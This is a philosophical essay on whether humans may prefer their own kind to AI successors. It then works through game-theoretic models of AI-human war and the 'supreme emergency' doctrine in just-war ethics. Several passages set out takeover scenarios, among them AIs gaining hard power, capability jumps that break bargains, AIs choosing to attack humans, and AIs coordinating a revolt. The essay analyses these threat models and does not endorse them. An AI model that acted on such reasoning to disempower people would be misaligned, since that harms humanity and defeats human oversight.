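In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and reliably indulge their descendants, even different ones. He classes future AIs as descendants, so on his view wariness is the wrong response to them.

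Hanson means "descendant" literally. On his account of general Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes that also tend to cause more of the same. DNA is only one way to produce them. Culture has long driven most of human evolution, so a teacher whose pupils copy her habits has cultural descendants among them. A novel has descendants if it leads other writers to produce similar novels. A pebble that knocks other pebbles downhill also has descendants of a kind, but they soon come to rest. He thinks advanced AIs are better candidates than any of these, because they already inherit nearly everything in human culture that they can, and their lineage could continue indefinitely.

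Readers objected in the comments that people care about particular humans they know, and about humanity because of what its members share, rather than about descendants as such. This seems right to me about most people's motives, but it doesn't refute Hanson, because his claim is about which motives make sense.

A bigger difficulty with his definition is that if even pebbles and computer viruses can have descendants, we need more reason to make way for something than that it is our descendant. Hanson partly allows for this by ranking descendants. He considers those most worth indulging to be the ones that inherit more of our features, need our support, seem likely to spread widely, and do the least harm to our other descendants. By that last standard, an AI that killed our grandchildren would be a poor candidate for indulgence. So we need to know how AIs are likely to behave before we can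 decide whether to indulge them.

### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's criticism in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
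2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So their greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary partiality for their own group.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. If AIs are more likely to kill us, fearing them more is no more arbitrary than fearing a murderous neighbour more than a peaceful one. Carlsmith points out that liberal tolerance never required anyone to give such a neighbour power. He also denies that the people best known for worrying about AI are prejudiced in the ordinary way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, expects AI to destroy humanity by default, but he would care about the welfare of a sentient machine and doesn't mind that it's made of silicon.

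Hanson gives two arguments for the second step. The first is that AIs will resemble us, because companies will design them to fill jobs that humans do now. The second is that law and social incentives will restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith finds this under-argued. An AI could fit smoothly into an office without sharing its colleagues' values. Laws restrain people partly because someone can enforce them, so it isn't clear that they would still protect humans once AIs had most of the hard power.

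Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's other argument, that future humans will resemble us less than we expect. Suppose human values would drift until our descendants cared about nothing we could recognise as worthwhile, like the agent in philosophers' stock example that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Carlsmith says that if we care about what the future contains, this gives us a reason to influence the values of future *humans* as well, but not to stop worrying about AIs.

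Hanson would ask whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more Greek. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad that nobody replaced them with a person of different values. If we carelessly brought about a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood us. Aristotle defended slavery, but the arguments against it might have changed his mind, in which case abolition would be a success by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason explains most of the change in values. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after careful reflection, their example gives us little reason to leave the future alone.

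Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what later minds will value, and he thinks Hanson is right to press the point. He distinguishes choosing who will exist from altering someone who already does. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who loves paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who loves duty, you haven't brainwashed Sally. But he admits that current AI training methods don't look like creating a mind from scratch, so brainwashing is a more serious worry there.

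The dispute involves both a factual question about how AIs will behave and a moral question about whether humans may prefer their own side even if AIs behave well. One can separate the two by asking a worried person to imagine being certain that AIs would harm nobody and would lead lives as rich as ours. If her worry disappears, she was afraid of being killed or of a worthless future, and Hanson was wrong about her motives. If she still wants humans to inherit the Earth, she is partial and needs to defend her partiality.

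### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, opposes the replacement of humanity by AI because she prefers her own kind, a preference she traces to biology. She also prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and doesn't think she has to show that her relatives are better. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a theory of objective value that required human bodies in any good future, but she sees no reason her preferences should have to follow from such a theory.

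She expects most people to want their own descendants to exist, and hopes they will cooperate to protect that. She doesn't ask anyone else to value her family above their own. She also worries about seemingly benevolent futures in which humans survive but may no longer have children without enhancing them. Her defence is close to Williams's "more important to us", and it avoids Hanson's accusation of disguised partiality because she is open about her partiality.

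The appeal to biology is the weak part of the argument for siding with humans. One critic replied that he has a biologically hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. People can have an urge without endorsing it. A defender can answer that the urge to hurt opponents damages other things we care about, while a fondness for humans need not. But the critic thought that this fondness sometimes would, for instance if people who also valued happiness and diversity of every kind excluded sentient machines.

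It's also doubtful that biology gives us loyalty to a whole species. Evolution plausibly favoured care for one's children and allies. Children have been found to put humans first less strongly than adults do, which suggests that upbringing matters. Panickssery's comparison with family faces the old objection that most humans are strangers to each other.

Someone who sides with humans may not need very strong reasons to oppose building AIs that would replace us. The newcomers in the earlier examples already exist, so any policy against them harms someone, but most of the AIs that might replace us don't exist yet. A couple who decide against a third child don't wrong the child they never have, and liking their family as it is is reason enough. Humans could similarly decline to build their successors just because they like being human. Page reportedly thought it would be wrong to restrain digital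 minds, but he overlooked this difference unless he meant minds that were already running. Once a conscious AI exists, preferring humans doesn't justify mistreating it, just as wanting a small family doesn't justify neglecting a third child who has been born.

Some people would say they owe their loyalty to the humans who are alive now, and that "the species" matters only because those people care about it. Loyalty to living people and loyalty to the species usually lead to the same choices, but AI could bring them into conflict. Suppose a new system will probably cure heart disease, but will also make it likely that people stop having human children within two centuries. A man of seventy with a failing heart has a strong interest in building it. His granddaughter may want both his recovery and great-grandchildren of her own. Someone loyal to the species could tell him to die so that it can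 continue, which is a lot to ask for the sake of people who may never exist if he refuses.

Loyalty to living people seems easier to justify, since it concerns individuals who can benefit or be harmed. It also rules out killing them to make room for machines. But it protects humanity only as far as the living want it protected. If they came to prefer digital successors, this loyalty would give no reason to stop them.

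### A hospital and a data centre

In practice, we may not know whether an AI system is conscious, and there could be an enormous number of such systems. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of recent books on which beings deserve moral concern, Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider whether human interests should sometimes give way to those of insects and AI systems like these.

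A made-up case shows how numbers can produce that result. A storm leaves enough power for either a hospital with 1,000 patients or a data centre running a million copies of an AI system. Whoever loses power is lost for good. Suppose there's a 1% chance that the copies are conscious, and that if they are, each has as much to lose as a patient. Multiplying the number by the chance gives

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10{,}000,$$

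which is ten times the number of patients. An impartialist who goes by expected totals should therefore save the data centre. A humanist would have to give each human life more than ten times the usual weight to avoid this conclusion.

But the copies all run the same program, so probably either all of them are conscious or none is. Saving them means accepting a 99% chance that 1,000 people die to protect machines that feel nothing. An impartialist could refuse that gamble without being biased towards humans, because she would refuse the same odds if the million were insects. She might also notice that a company could get priority in the next storm by starting another million copies. If the company has stored the program elsewhere, a copy may not lose its life when the power fails, and a million similar copies may not have a million separate lives to lose.

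Uncertainty about consciousness is most damaging to Page's reported view. If AI outlives us and no AI is conscious, the universe will contain a great deal of intelligence and nobody to enjoy it, which few people would call "fine". Hanson's definition of a descendant doesn't require consciousness, so an AI could meet it even if there is no one there to indulge. He counts doubts about AI experience among the signs of partiality, but a person can have such doubts because the question is difficult. A commenter on his essay compared AI to grey goo, an imagined swarm of machines that copies itself mindlessly, and suggested that many of Hanson's opponents think AIs may have no values at all, rather than different values from ours.

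Carlsmith's reasons for caution apply whether or not AI systems are conscious, since an unconscious system could still kill people. But locking down a system that suffers needs a justification that locking down a mere tool doesn't, because a tool can't be wronged. Panickssery's preference doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious either, though how far she may act on it does.

### Why a bargain might fail

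Suppose the AIs exist, have their own aims, and are strong enough to resist us. Humans who want to fight them have to show that less harmful options, most obviously a deal, would not work.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a model that political scientists developed for wars between states. Because war is destructive, there should in principle always be some division of what is at stake that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, if humans have a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the total by fighting, then war is worth 50% of the total to humans and 30% to the AIs. Both sides would therefore do better with any settlement that gives humans between 50% and 70%.

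Goldstein argues that two familiar causes of war are especially likely to prevent such a settlement. One is bad information. If humans think they have an 80% chance of winning and the AIs put their own chance at 70%, humans will hold out for at least 70% and the AIs for at least 60%, so no division can satisfy both. States can count each other's tanks, but it's much harder to measure what an AI can do or to read its intentions from its inner workings. AIs and humans may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

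The other cause is that neither side may be able to commit to a settlement. Suppose humans have a 60% chance of winning today, but only a 20% chance after the AIs' next improvement. The AIs may sincerely offer a generous settlement now, but next year they could demand a new one, and humans would then have to accept a share of 30% or less. Even if the AIs gave up everything for the first year, humans who expected to live with the settlement for four years or more would do better to fight immediately. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capability make this problem severe. He adds that humans and AIs may lack the shared landmarks, such as recognised borders, that help human enemies agree where to stop.

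His proposed remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their improvement, designing AIs to be more like humans, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. People who disagree about loyalty to humanity could still agree on the first two.

### Attack or hold back

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein analyse the conflict as a game in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Humans and misaligned AIs (AIs with goals that humans don't want them to have) can each try to destroy or permanently disempower the other, or hold back. Salib and Goldstein argue that by default this is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, but both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs below are invented to show this structure, and the humans' payoff is listed first.

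| | AIs hold back | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs hold back, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and only 3 by holding back. If the AIs attack, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. This can happen whenever the two sides want different things and each would be safer with the other out of the way, even if neither hates the other or feels any loyalty to its own kind.

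Salib and Goldstein propose changing both sides' incentives by giving AIs some of the legal rights that corporations have, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little for human safety. Economic rights would let humans and AIs make many small exchanges that benefit both, and a side that destroyed the other would lose all future exchanges.

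We can add this to the table by supposing that lasting peace brings each side an extra gain, *g*, from trade. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 + *g*. If *g* is more than 1, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But both sides attacking is still stable, because holding back alone is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side will hold back, holding back is the better choice only when

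$$p(3+g) > 4p + (1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } pg > 1.$$

With a gain of 2, each side must think the other more likely than not to hold back, but with a gain of 10, a little over a 10% chance is enough. So peace can survive a good deal of mistrust if there is plenty to trade.

If AIs eventually do everything better and more cheaply than humans, they could gain so little from trading with humans that attacking would benefit them more. Property rights might by then have made them richer and harder to resist. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to grant AIs rights looks most promising while humans still control things that AIs want, but that is also when humans are likely to feel the least need to grant them.

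The unmodified game gives each side a motive to attack but no moral justification. An AI that hasn't attacked anyone, and would keep a bargain if it could get one, hasn't made itself liable to attack just because humans are nervous about the payoffs. Humans might reply that waiting is too dangerous. That could sometimes be true, particularly if a sudden jump in capability were about to leave them defenceless and they had good evidence that the AIs meant to use it against them. Attacking first might then be their only defence.

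But humans write the laws and decide which systems to build. If they create a rival, deny it any lawful way to trade, and then destroy it because they can't trust it, they have helped create the necessity they use as a defense. Nora would be in a similar position if she had nailed her bathroom door shut before the intruder arrived and then said she had nowhere to hide. She could still defend herself, and so could the billions of people who had no say in how the AIs were built. The people who did have a say would bear some of the blame for the killing, and a humanist who expects a war has a strong reason to oppose building the enemy.

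The table also treats humans and AIs as two players, each with a single will. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay doubts that AIs would unite this way. Clever people could in principle unite against everyone else, the reader argues, but they don't think of themselves as a class, and they want different things. An AI planning a revolt would also have to tell other AIs, and any of them might reveal the plan. Another reader replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on our side, and that without them the result could be much the same for us even if the AIs never united. If the AIs do divide, though, some may side with humans against others, and people attacked by one AI will have no quarrel with AIs in general.

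## Do moral rules still apply when a group's survival is at stake?

Humans who destroyed a rival because waiting seemed too dangerous would probably say afterwards that they had no choice. People say this about many desperate acts, and they don't always mean the same thing.

Suppose the last thousand humans live in a mountain fortress. A hostile faction of the newcomers is on its way and will kill them all in the morning. The humans can't beat it. But they can set fire to a town in the valley, where ten thousand other newcomers live, and the fighters will then turn back to rescue their relatives. Nobody in the town has any part in the attack. The humans burn it, and they survive. Years later they disagree about what they did:

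- *Suspension*: moral rules hold only while people can afford to keep them, so nothing anybody did that night was wrong.
- *Excuse*: burning the town was wrong, but nobody can blame people who were about to die.
- *Competing interest*: it was wrong, and the humans had a stronger reason to live than to do right.
- *Override*: it was right, though terrible, because the end of humanity would have been morally worse.

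Someone who says that survival is "outside ethics" could mean any of the first three views. Suspension means that the rule no longer applies, while excuse means that breaking it was wrong but not blameworthy. On the third view, the act is still morally wrong, but something other than morality matters more. Override stays within ethics, because it is a claim about what matters most morally. The difference matters to the survivors of the town. If the rules were suspended, the survivors have no complaint. If the humans were merely excused, they owe the survivors an apology and help with rebuilding. If the humans were right, an impartial stranger might have had reason to help them burn the town.

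The ordinary right of self-defence doesn't settle the case, since it would let the humans shoot the fighters but not burn their families' homes.

### Where the rules run out

In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to demand the submission of Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue, and nobody knows how closely it follows what was said. His Athenians refuse to discuss who is in the right. They claim that justice is a question only between parties of equal power, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They advise the Melians to think about saving themselves and forget about honour. They add that mercy towards Melos would threaten their own security, because their subjects would take it as a sign of weakness.

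The Athenians' argument is a poor one for suspending moral rules when a group's survival is at stake. Their main claim is about power, and the Melians were the ones in danger. If that claim were true, justice would not apply between a strong group and a weak one even when neither was in danger, and the newcomers could use the same argument against us.

The Melians replied that Athens had an interest in preserving fair dealing because it might one day need it too. They refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. Twelve years later Athens lost the war. According to Xenophon, the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to Melos, and Corinth and Thebes wanted the city destroyed. The Spartans refused, citing the service Athens had done Greece in its greatest danger. They may have had strategic motives too, but the Athenians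 survived as a people partly because their enemies accepted the kind of reason the Athenian envoys had dismissed at Melos.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that nobody can be obliged to keep moral rules when no power is strong enough to make others keep them too. Anyone who did so would make himself prey to the others. So in this condition of war "the notions of right and wrong, justice and injustice, have there no place". People escape it by giving up most of their rights to a sovereign. But they do so in order to live, so we can't interpret anything they say as giving up the right to resist being killed. Hobbes concludes that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, and that even a condemned criminal may struggle with the guards who lead him to the scaffold.

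Sovereigns have nobody above them, so Hobbes thinks they face each other as individuals would without a state. Humans and newcomers would be in the same position. Even then, he thinks we must want peace and seek it when it's safe, and he condemns revenge that serves no future good. If the humans in the fortress had burned the town out of spite, with no hope of turning the fighters back, Hobbes could criticise them too.

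Hobbes also gives a group's survival much less protection than readers might expect. The right that nobody can give up belongs to each person separately. He does say that everyone able to bear arms must fight when the state needs all of them. But subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, and after that they may submit to a conqueror who can. If the newcomers offered safety to any human who accepted their rule, a follower of Hobbes could take the offer, even if doing so ended human self-government and, in time, humanity.

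David Hume thought that justice, by which he mostly meant rules about property, exists because it is useful. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that these rules lapse in emergencies where they no longer do any good. He thinks it is obviously no crime for shipwreck survivors to seize whatever will keep them afloat, regardless of who owned it. Nor would people starving in a besieged city die out of respect for the rules of property. He says that war also suspends justice between the two sides. The laws of war replace it because they are useful in that situation, and he thinks a civilised nation may drop even these when it fights barbarians who observe none.

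Hume's examples of shipwreck and siege concern property, such as planks and bread. They don't show that a drowning man may hold someone else's head under water. Hume judges rules of justice by their usefulness, and a rule about who owns a plank stops being useful when everyone is drowning. By the same standard, a rule against massacring uninvolved people still applies in an emergency, because it is hardly needed in quiet times and does most of its good when somebody is desperate.

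Hume also keeps compassion separate from justice. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. This view is kinder than the Athenians', but humans may like it less if they imagine a more powerful newcomer applying it to them.

If moral rules were suspended that night and nothing could be unjust, the faction did no wrong by coming to kill the humans. The humans could fear the faction and fight it, but they couldn't accuse it of anything. Most people who say that survival comes before morality also believe that the attackers are murderers, and those beliefs contradict each other.

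### The man on the plank

Immanuel Kant also discusses a shipwreck in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in which a man saves himself from drowning by pushing another man off a floating plank. Kant denies that necessity gives him any right to do it, because the other man had done nothing to him and no emergency can make a wrong act lawful. But Kant also argues that a criminal law against it would be useless because it couldn't deter him. The worst a law can threaten is execution, which would come later and only if a court convicted him, whereas he will certainly drown without the plank. Kant therefore calls the act unpunishable, but not blameless.

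So Kant only excuses the man from punishment. In an earlier essay he says we have a duty to preserve our lives only if we can do it without committing a crime, but that our duty not to kill someone who is doing us no harm is unconditional. Many people would be gentler and say that a man that terrified isn't fully to blame.

*Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) describes how the philosopher Brian Orend extends this gentler view to whole countries. Orend begins with a man who grabs an innocent bystander as a shield against a murderer. We despise him at first, but on reflection we may excuse him if he was so frightened that he acted out of animal instinct. Orend thinks a country facing annihilation is in a similar position: whatever it does will be a serious wrong, its instincts will take over, and if it kills innocent people, it does wrong under extreme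 duress.

Primoratz answers that countries don't make decisions in a panic. A soldier might panic and shoot civilians, but governments discuss such things in committees, where people weigh the alternatives. If a minister panicked, his colleagues would send him out of the room.

A little evidence also suggests that danger doesn't drive out moral scruples as reliably as Orend supposes. In a 1941 British opinion poll, about three quarters of people in rural northern areas, which German bombers had barely touched, wanted to bomb Germany in reprisal for its raids. In central London, which the bombers had hit hard, only 45 per cent did. This was only one poll, and it was about revenge rather than survival.

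Excuses also apply poorly to planned acts. If the humans in the fortress had stacked firewood around the town ten years earlier as a precaution, they couldn't plead panic. Nor could anyone plead panic about an extinction three hundred years away. Kant's reasoning also fails in that case, because a politician who ordered a massacre to prevent the extinction wouldn't be facing imminent death himself, so the threat of prison could easily deter him.

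### Self-interest and the deserter

Savulescu answers Williams's question about the wise visitors by appealing to a competing interest. He thinks a human may resist them, and compares her to a deaf person whom somebody wants to kill for the sake of a better world. In the passage Grau quotes, Savulescu says that morality and self-interest can be separate sources of reasons. Morality may require a man to die for his country, but self-interest "might rationally justify" his desertion.

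Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams. Williams's challenge was to justify resistance from within a universal morality, without appealing to loyalty to humans, but Savulescu justifies it by setting morality aside.

Grau is right about the challenge, but Savulescu's answer could still be true, and it isn't eccentric. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, worried that reason might tell us both to pursue our own good and to pursue everyone's, with no higher principle to settle conflicts between them. If so, a human who resisted the visitors would be acting rationally but wrongly. She would have to admit that the visitors were in the right, and she couldn't appeal to morality when asking others for help.

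Savulescu's example is a bigger problem for a defender of group survival than Grau notices. The deserter saves himself by abandoning his country, but groups in danger survive largely because some members set self-interest aside. In the fortress, each human's interest happens to coincide with the survival of humanity. If the faction offered safe passage to anyone who agreed never to have children, most people would accept out of self-interest, and humanity would end a few decades later.

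A man's self-interest could extend to a group that outlives him if his good consisted in getting whatever he wants. If he wanted there to be humans in the year 2400, their absence would be bad for him even though he had been dead for centuries. But Derek Parfit pointed out that this theory makes too many things good for us. If I meet a sick stranger on a train, hope that she recovers and never hear of her again, her recovery years later doesn't seem to make *my* life go better.

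It is more plausible that some people's projects depend on what happens after they die. The woman who spent her life recording dying languages would have worked largely in vain if everyone disappeared the week after her funeral. But few people have a project like hers, and her stake in the future probably doesn't reach three hundred years ahead. It also seems much weaker than her interest in not being killed tonight. It would be odd if such a stake were strong enough to override morality when ten thousand lives weighed against it.

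Many people care about future humans for those humans' own sake. This motive can be powerful, but it is loyalty or benevolence rather than self-interest, and we can ask, as with any loyalty, what it permits us to do to outsiders. Politicians obscure this when they speak of the "national interest" as separate from morality. A minister who puts her country's survival first usually risks little herself. She is making moral claims on behalf of the people she represents.

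### Walzer's supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argues that a community's survival can sometimes outweigh the rights of innocent people. He calls such a case a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Churchill, and says the danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

Walzer wants to exclude a looser idea that the British politician Stanley Baldwin voiced in 1932. Baldwin doubted that any treaty could prevent the bombing of cities, because a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer replies that individuals don't always kill innocent people to save themselves, and that we often think they have a duty to accept the risk. Losing a war also isn't always like dying. A defeated country may lose only a province or a large sum of money, and leaders who face only that can't claim a supreme emergency.

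Nazism was different. Walzer calls it "evil objectified in the world" and believes that both conditions held for Britain from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 until the summer of 1942. In June 1940 British bomber crews still had orders to identify particular targets. After the German raid on Coventry in November, their commanders told them to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 they were to aim at built-up areas instead of dockyards or factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, picked out working-class housing as the main target and hoped to make a third of all Germans homeless by 1943.

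British bombers could hardly have hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that about two thirds of the planes managed to attack their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. While Britain had no other way of attacking Germany, Walzer treats the decision to bomb German cities as a wager of a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory. He thinks Britain's leaders had to make that bet if they had looked for alternatives and honestly judged that Germany would otherwise probably win.

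Walzer doesn't defend most of the bombing that followed. In July 1942 Churchill said that the Russian and American war efforts had opened other possibilities, but the raids continued until the spring of 1945. They killed some 300,000 Germans, the great majority after the emergency had passed. Walzer puts the deaths at Dresden at about 100,000. German historians have since estimated no more than 25,000, but even the lower number doesn't justify the raid, since the war was almost won. Walzer also rejects the defence that the bombing shortened the war and so saved lives on balance.

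He rejects the same defence of Hiroshima. The Americans claimed that the atomic bomb prevented a greater slaughter, but they would have caused much of that slaughter themselves, through more firebombing and an invasion to force an unconditional surrender. They could have tried to negotiate instead. The same objection would apply to humans who destroyed a peaceful rival to avoid a war that they themselves were about to start.

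In Walzer's account of supreme emergency, the innocent keep their rights, but something weightier overrides them. He says that killing them is still a kind of blasphemy, and that leaders who order it take on the burden of a crime. He sometimes sounds as if he believes in suspension instead, as when he writes that "necessity knows no rules".

### Why a people and not a person?

An individual in mortal danger may attack only her attackers, and Walzer admits he isn't sure he can explain why a community may do more. He doesn't think communities have a mysterious higher life of their own. He also doubts that large nations have more licence than small ones, as they would if the explanation were the number of people in a nation. He adds that leaders may sacrifice themselves for the moral law, but not their countrymen.

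This last argument has a gap. If none of the thousand humans may burn the town to save her own life, it's unclear how they could authorise a leader to do it for them. Similarly, a lawyer may do many things for her clients, but not something that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

So Walzer is left with the argument that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. A community's members share a way of life that their ancestors developed and they mean to pass on. In a later essay, which Primoratz quotes, Walzer says that the community's "ongoingness" is at risk, and that only the destruction of humanity itself would be a greater loss. He thinks the group's survival has value in addition to the value of its members' lives.

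Daniel Statman, an Israeli philosopher, saw how many deaths this extra value would have to justify. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, reconstructs his objection. In the example, a small, decent country faces extermination by a large, evil one that threatens nobody else. It can save itself only with weapons of mass destruction, which will kill more innocent people than it has citizens. Those who believe in a supreme emergency exemption usually say that the country may use these weapons, but doing so can't be the lesser evil, at least if we measure evil in lives.

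The fortress shows the size of the problem. Let *G* be the value of humanity's continuing, measured in lives and added to the thousand lives at stake. Let *k* be the extra badness of killing, as in the dry valley. Burning the town is the lesser evil only if

$$1{,}000 + G > 10{,}000k.$$

If killing is no worse than failing to save, *G* must be more than 9,000. With the ratio of about 4.8 from Lazar's illustrative numbers, it must be more than 47,000. Someone could accept that figure if the group were the whole human species. But if the town had ten million inhabitants, *G* would have to be about a thousand times larger, and anyone who still favoured burning it would be treating the group's survival as worth almost any number of outsiders' lives. Walzer would dislike this calculation, since he calls this kind of accounting "bizarre" when people use it to defend the later bombing. Yet anyone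 who says that survival outweighs the town's rights is committed to some value of *G*, even a vague one.

Statman considers whether self-defence explains the exemption better, and finds that it doesn't. Numbers matter less in self-defence. If ten men try to murder you, you may kill all ten. Self-defence would also explain why the exemption seems not to cover natural disasters. The United States may not push an asteroid heading for New York towards Libya, however many New Yorkers it would save. But a street cleaner or a small child in the evil country isn't responsible for the attack in the way the ten men are responsible for theirs. Statman concludes that the exemption has no moral basis.

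Benbaji tries to defend Walzer by counting dehumanising murders rather than deaths. These are murders by killers who, like the Nazis, believe that their victims have no moral worth and that getting rid of them improves the world. He argues that such murders are worse than ordinary ones, so a country that kills more people to prevent them might still commit fewer of them, or none.

Most of us feel that the Holocaust was worse than an accident or a famine that killed as many. But the leaders of the small country would have to tell the families of the street cleaner and the child that these deaths were less bad because nobody had despised the victims. The theory also makes the exemption depend on the attackers' contempt rather than on the group's survival. Newcomers who killed every human with deep regret, because they needed the valley, wouldn't be dehumanising anyone, and neither would an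 AI that killed us without any beliefs about our worth. Benbaji's account would give humans less licence against these attackers than against ones who despised them, even though both would make humans extinct.

### Who may claim the exemption?

Walzer wrote about states, but C. A. J. Coady, an Australian philosopher, asks why only states should have the exemption. He defines terrorism as organised violence against noncombatants or their property for political purposes, which makes the British raids terrorism. Bertram (2005) explains in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* that Coady also accuses Walzer of a double standard, because Walzer sympathises with governments that had to decide without knowing enough but allows no such leeway to groups without a state. Nathanson (2010) finds the same inconsistency in *The supreme emergency exception*, since Walzer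 condemns all terrorism but defends the early bombing.

A stateless people can face extermination too, and an organisation fighting for it could make the same argument as Churchill's government. If what counts is a group's value to its members, Coady sees no obvious place to stop extending the exemption from moral rules. A huge corporation may be central to many people's lives, and a person's own survival may be central to hers. The exemption was tolerable because it was so rare, and each new claimant makes it less tolerable. We must therefore offer it to everyone or to no one, and Coady and Bertram both conclude that no one should have it.

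According to Primoratz, Walzer later conceded, in a remark added to an essay on terrorism, that a non-state group might be justified in using terrorism if it faced genocide, though he thought no recent terrorists had faced it. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends the doctrine as consistent and tightly limited.

The limits of the supreme emergency exemption depend on what "survival" means, and Walzer's wording ranges from a threat to morality to a threat to a community's "survival and freedom". Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises the possibility that our enemies could use the exemption too. If losing a state were enough, Germany's leaders could have claimed a supreme emergency early in 1945, when their state was weeks from destruction. That can't be right, and the obvious reason is that the Allies meant to end a regime and occupy a country, not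 to exterminate the Germans.

Primoratz accordingly narrows the exemption to what he calls a moral disaster. Only the extermination of an entire people, or its violent expulsion from its land, can justify deliberately killing civilians. He includes expulsion because a people needs a homeland to keep its way of life. Losing political independence doesn't qualify, and neither does enslavement, because slaves, unlike the dead, can hope for freedom. His reasoning would also exclude most corporations, because a people gives its members a framework for every part of their lives and connects them to a common past and future, which an employer rarely does. Because he speaks of peoples, a nation without a state could qualify.

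This is clearer and fairer than Walzer's version. The thousand humans in the fortress could claim the exemption, and so could the last thousand newcomers if humans were coming to kill them. It is still hard to see why expulsion qualifies if slavery doesn't, since exiles can hope to return and some peoples have kept their identity for centuries without a homeland.

Coady also complains, in a summary in Dissent, that the idea is "too elastic". Nathanson had made a similar objection in an earlier article. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans felt that their civilisation was in danger and that any means of defending it was justified, and Osama bin Laden's supporters probably felt the same about theirs. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule. That is true, but the risk is greater with this one because the people who apply it are frightened, they judge their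 own case, and a mistake kills thousands of innocent people. The doctrine could be correct about the fortress and still be a bad one to teach to governments.

Neither version would help humans much against the peaceful newcomers of our original story, because nobody is exterminating anyone and a danger three hundred years away isn't imminent. De Garis's Terrans, who want to strike before any artilect exists, would object to the imminence requirement, and they are partly right. Walzer requires imminence because people usually have other ways to prevent a distant danger. But if a rival's power could jump suddenly, the last chance to act might come well before the danger looked close. The Terrans would still have to show that this is the last chance, and that laws, treaties and simply declining to build the machines have all failed. They would also be killing other humans on the basis of a forecast,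 with much less evidence than Churchill's government had in 1940.

### What the court could not decide

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In a non-binding advisory opinion on 8 July 1996, the court found that using these weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict. But it couldn't conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake.

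The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and it passed on the casting vote of the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. The seven who voted against it had different reasons. Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance, while Rosalyn Higgins objected that the court had failed to answer the question. Some of those who voted in favour also disagreed. Carl-August Fleischhauer thought a state facing destruction might lawfully use the weapons as a last resort, but Bedjaoui didn't accept this.

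Benbaji thinks that the opinion supports Statman's reading of supreme emergency because the court spoke of self-defence, but this support is slight. In international law, self-defence concerns whether a state may use force at all, and the court said that force used in self-defence must also obey the law of armed conflict. That law forbids making civilians the object of attack, and the judges didn't say that the ban lapses when a state is about to fall. Some governments had argued that a small nuclear weapon could destroy warships at sea or troops in a desert without harming many civilians. The court's paragraph could therefore mean either that the judges left open only whether a nuclear strike could ever comply with the rules, or that they left open whether survival could override them.

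The court's opinion also does not say what it means for a state to survive. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990 and Czechoslovakia at the end of 1992, but their people lived on in other countries. A threat to a state may be a threat to exterminate its people, or only a threat to its government and borders. Walzer's critics have shown that this difference matters a great deal.

Bedjaoui explained his vote in a separate declaration. He said a state's right to survive was like a natural law, but denied that this right could release a state from the basic rules of humanitarian law. He also warned that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above everything else without hesitation, because a state that used nuclear weapons to save itself might endanger mankind's survival.

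## Is morality itself a tool for group survival?

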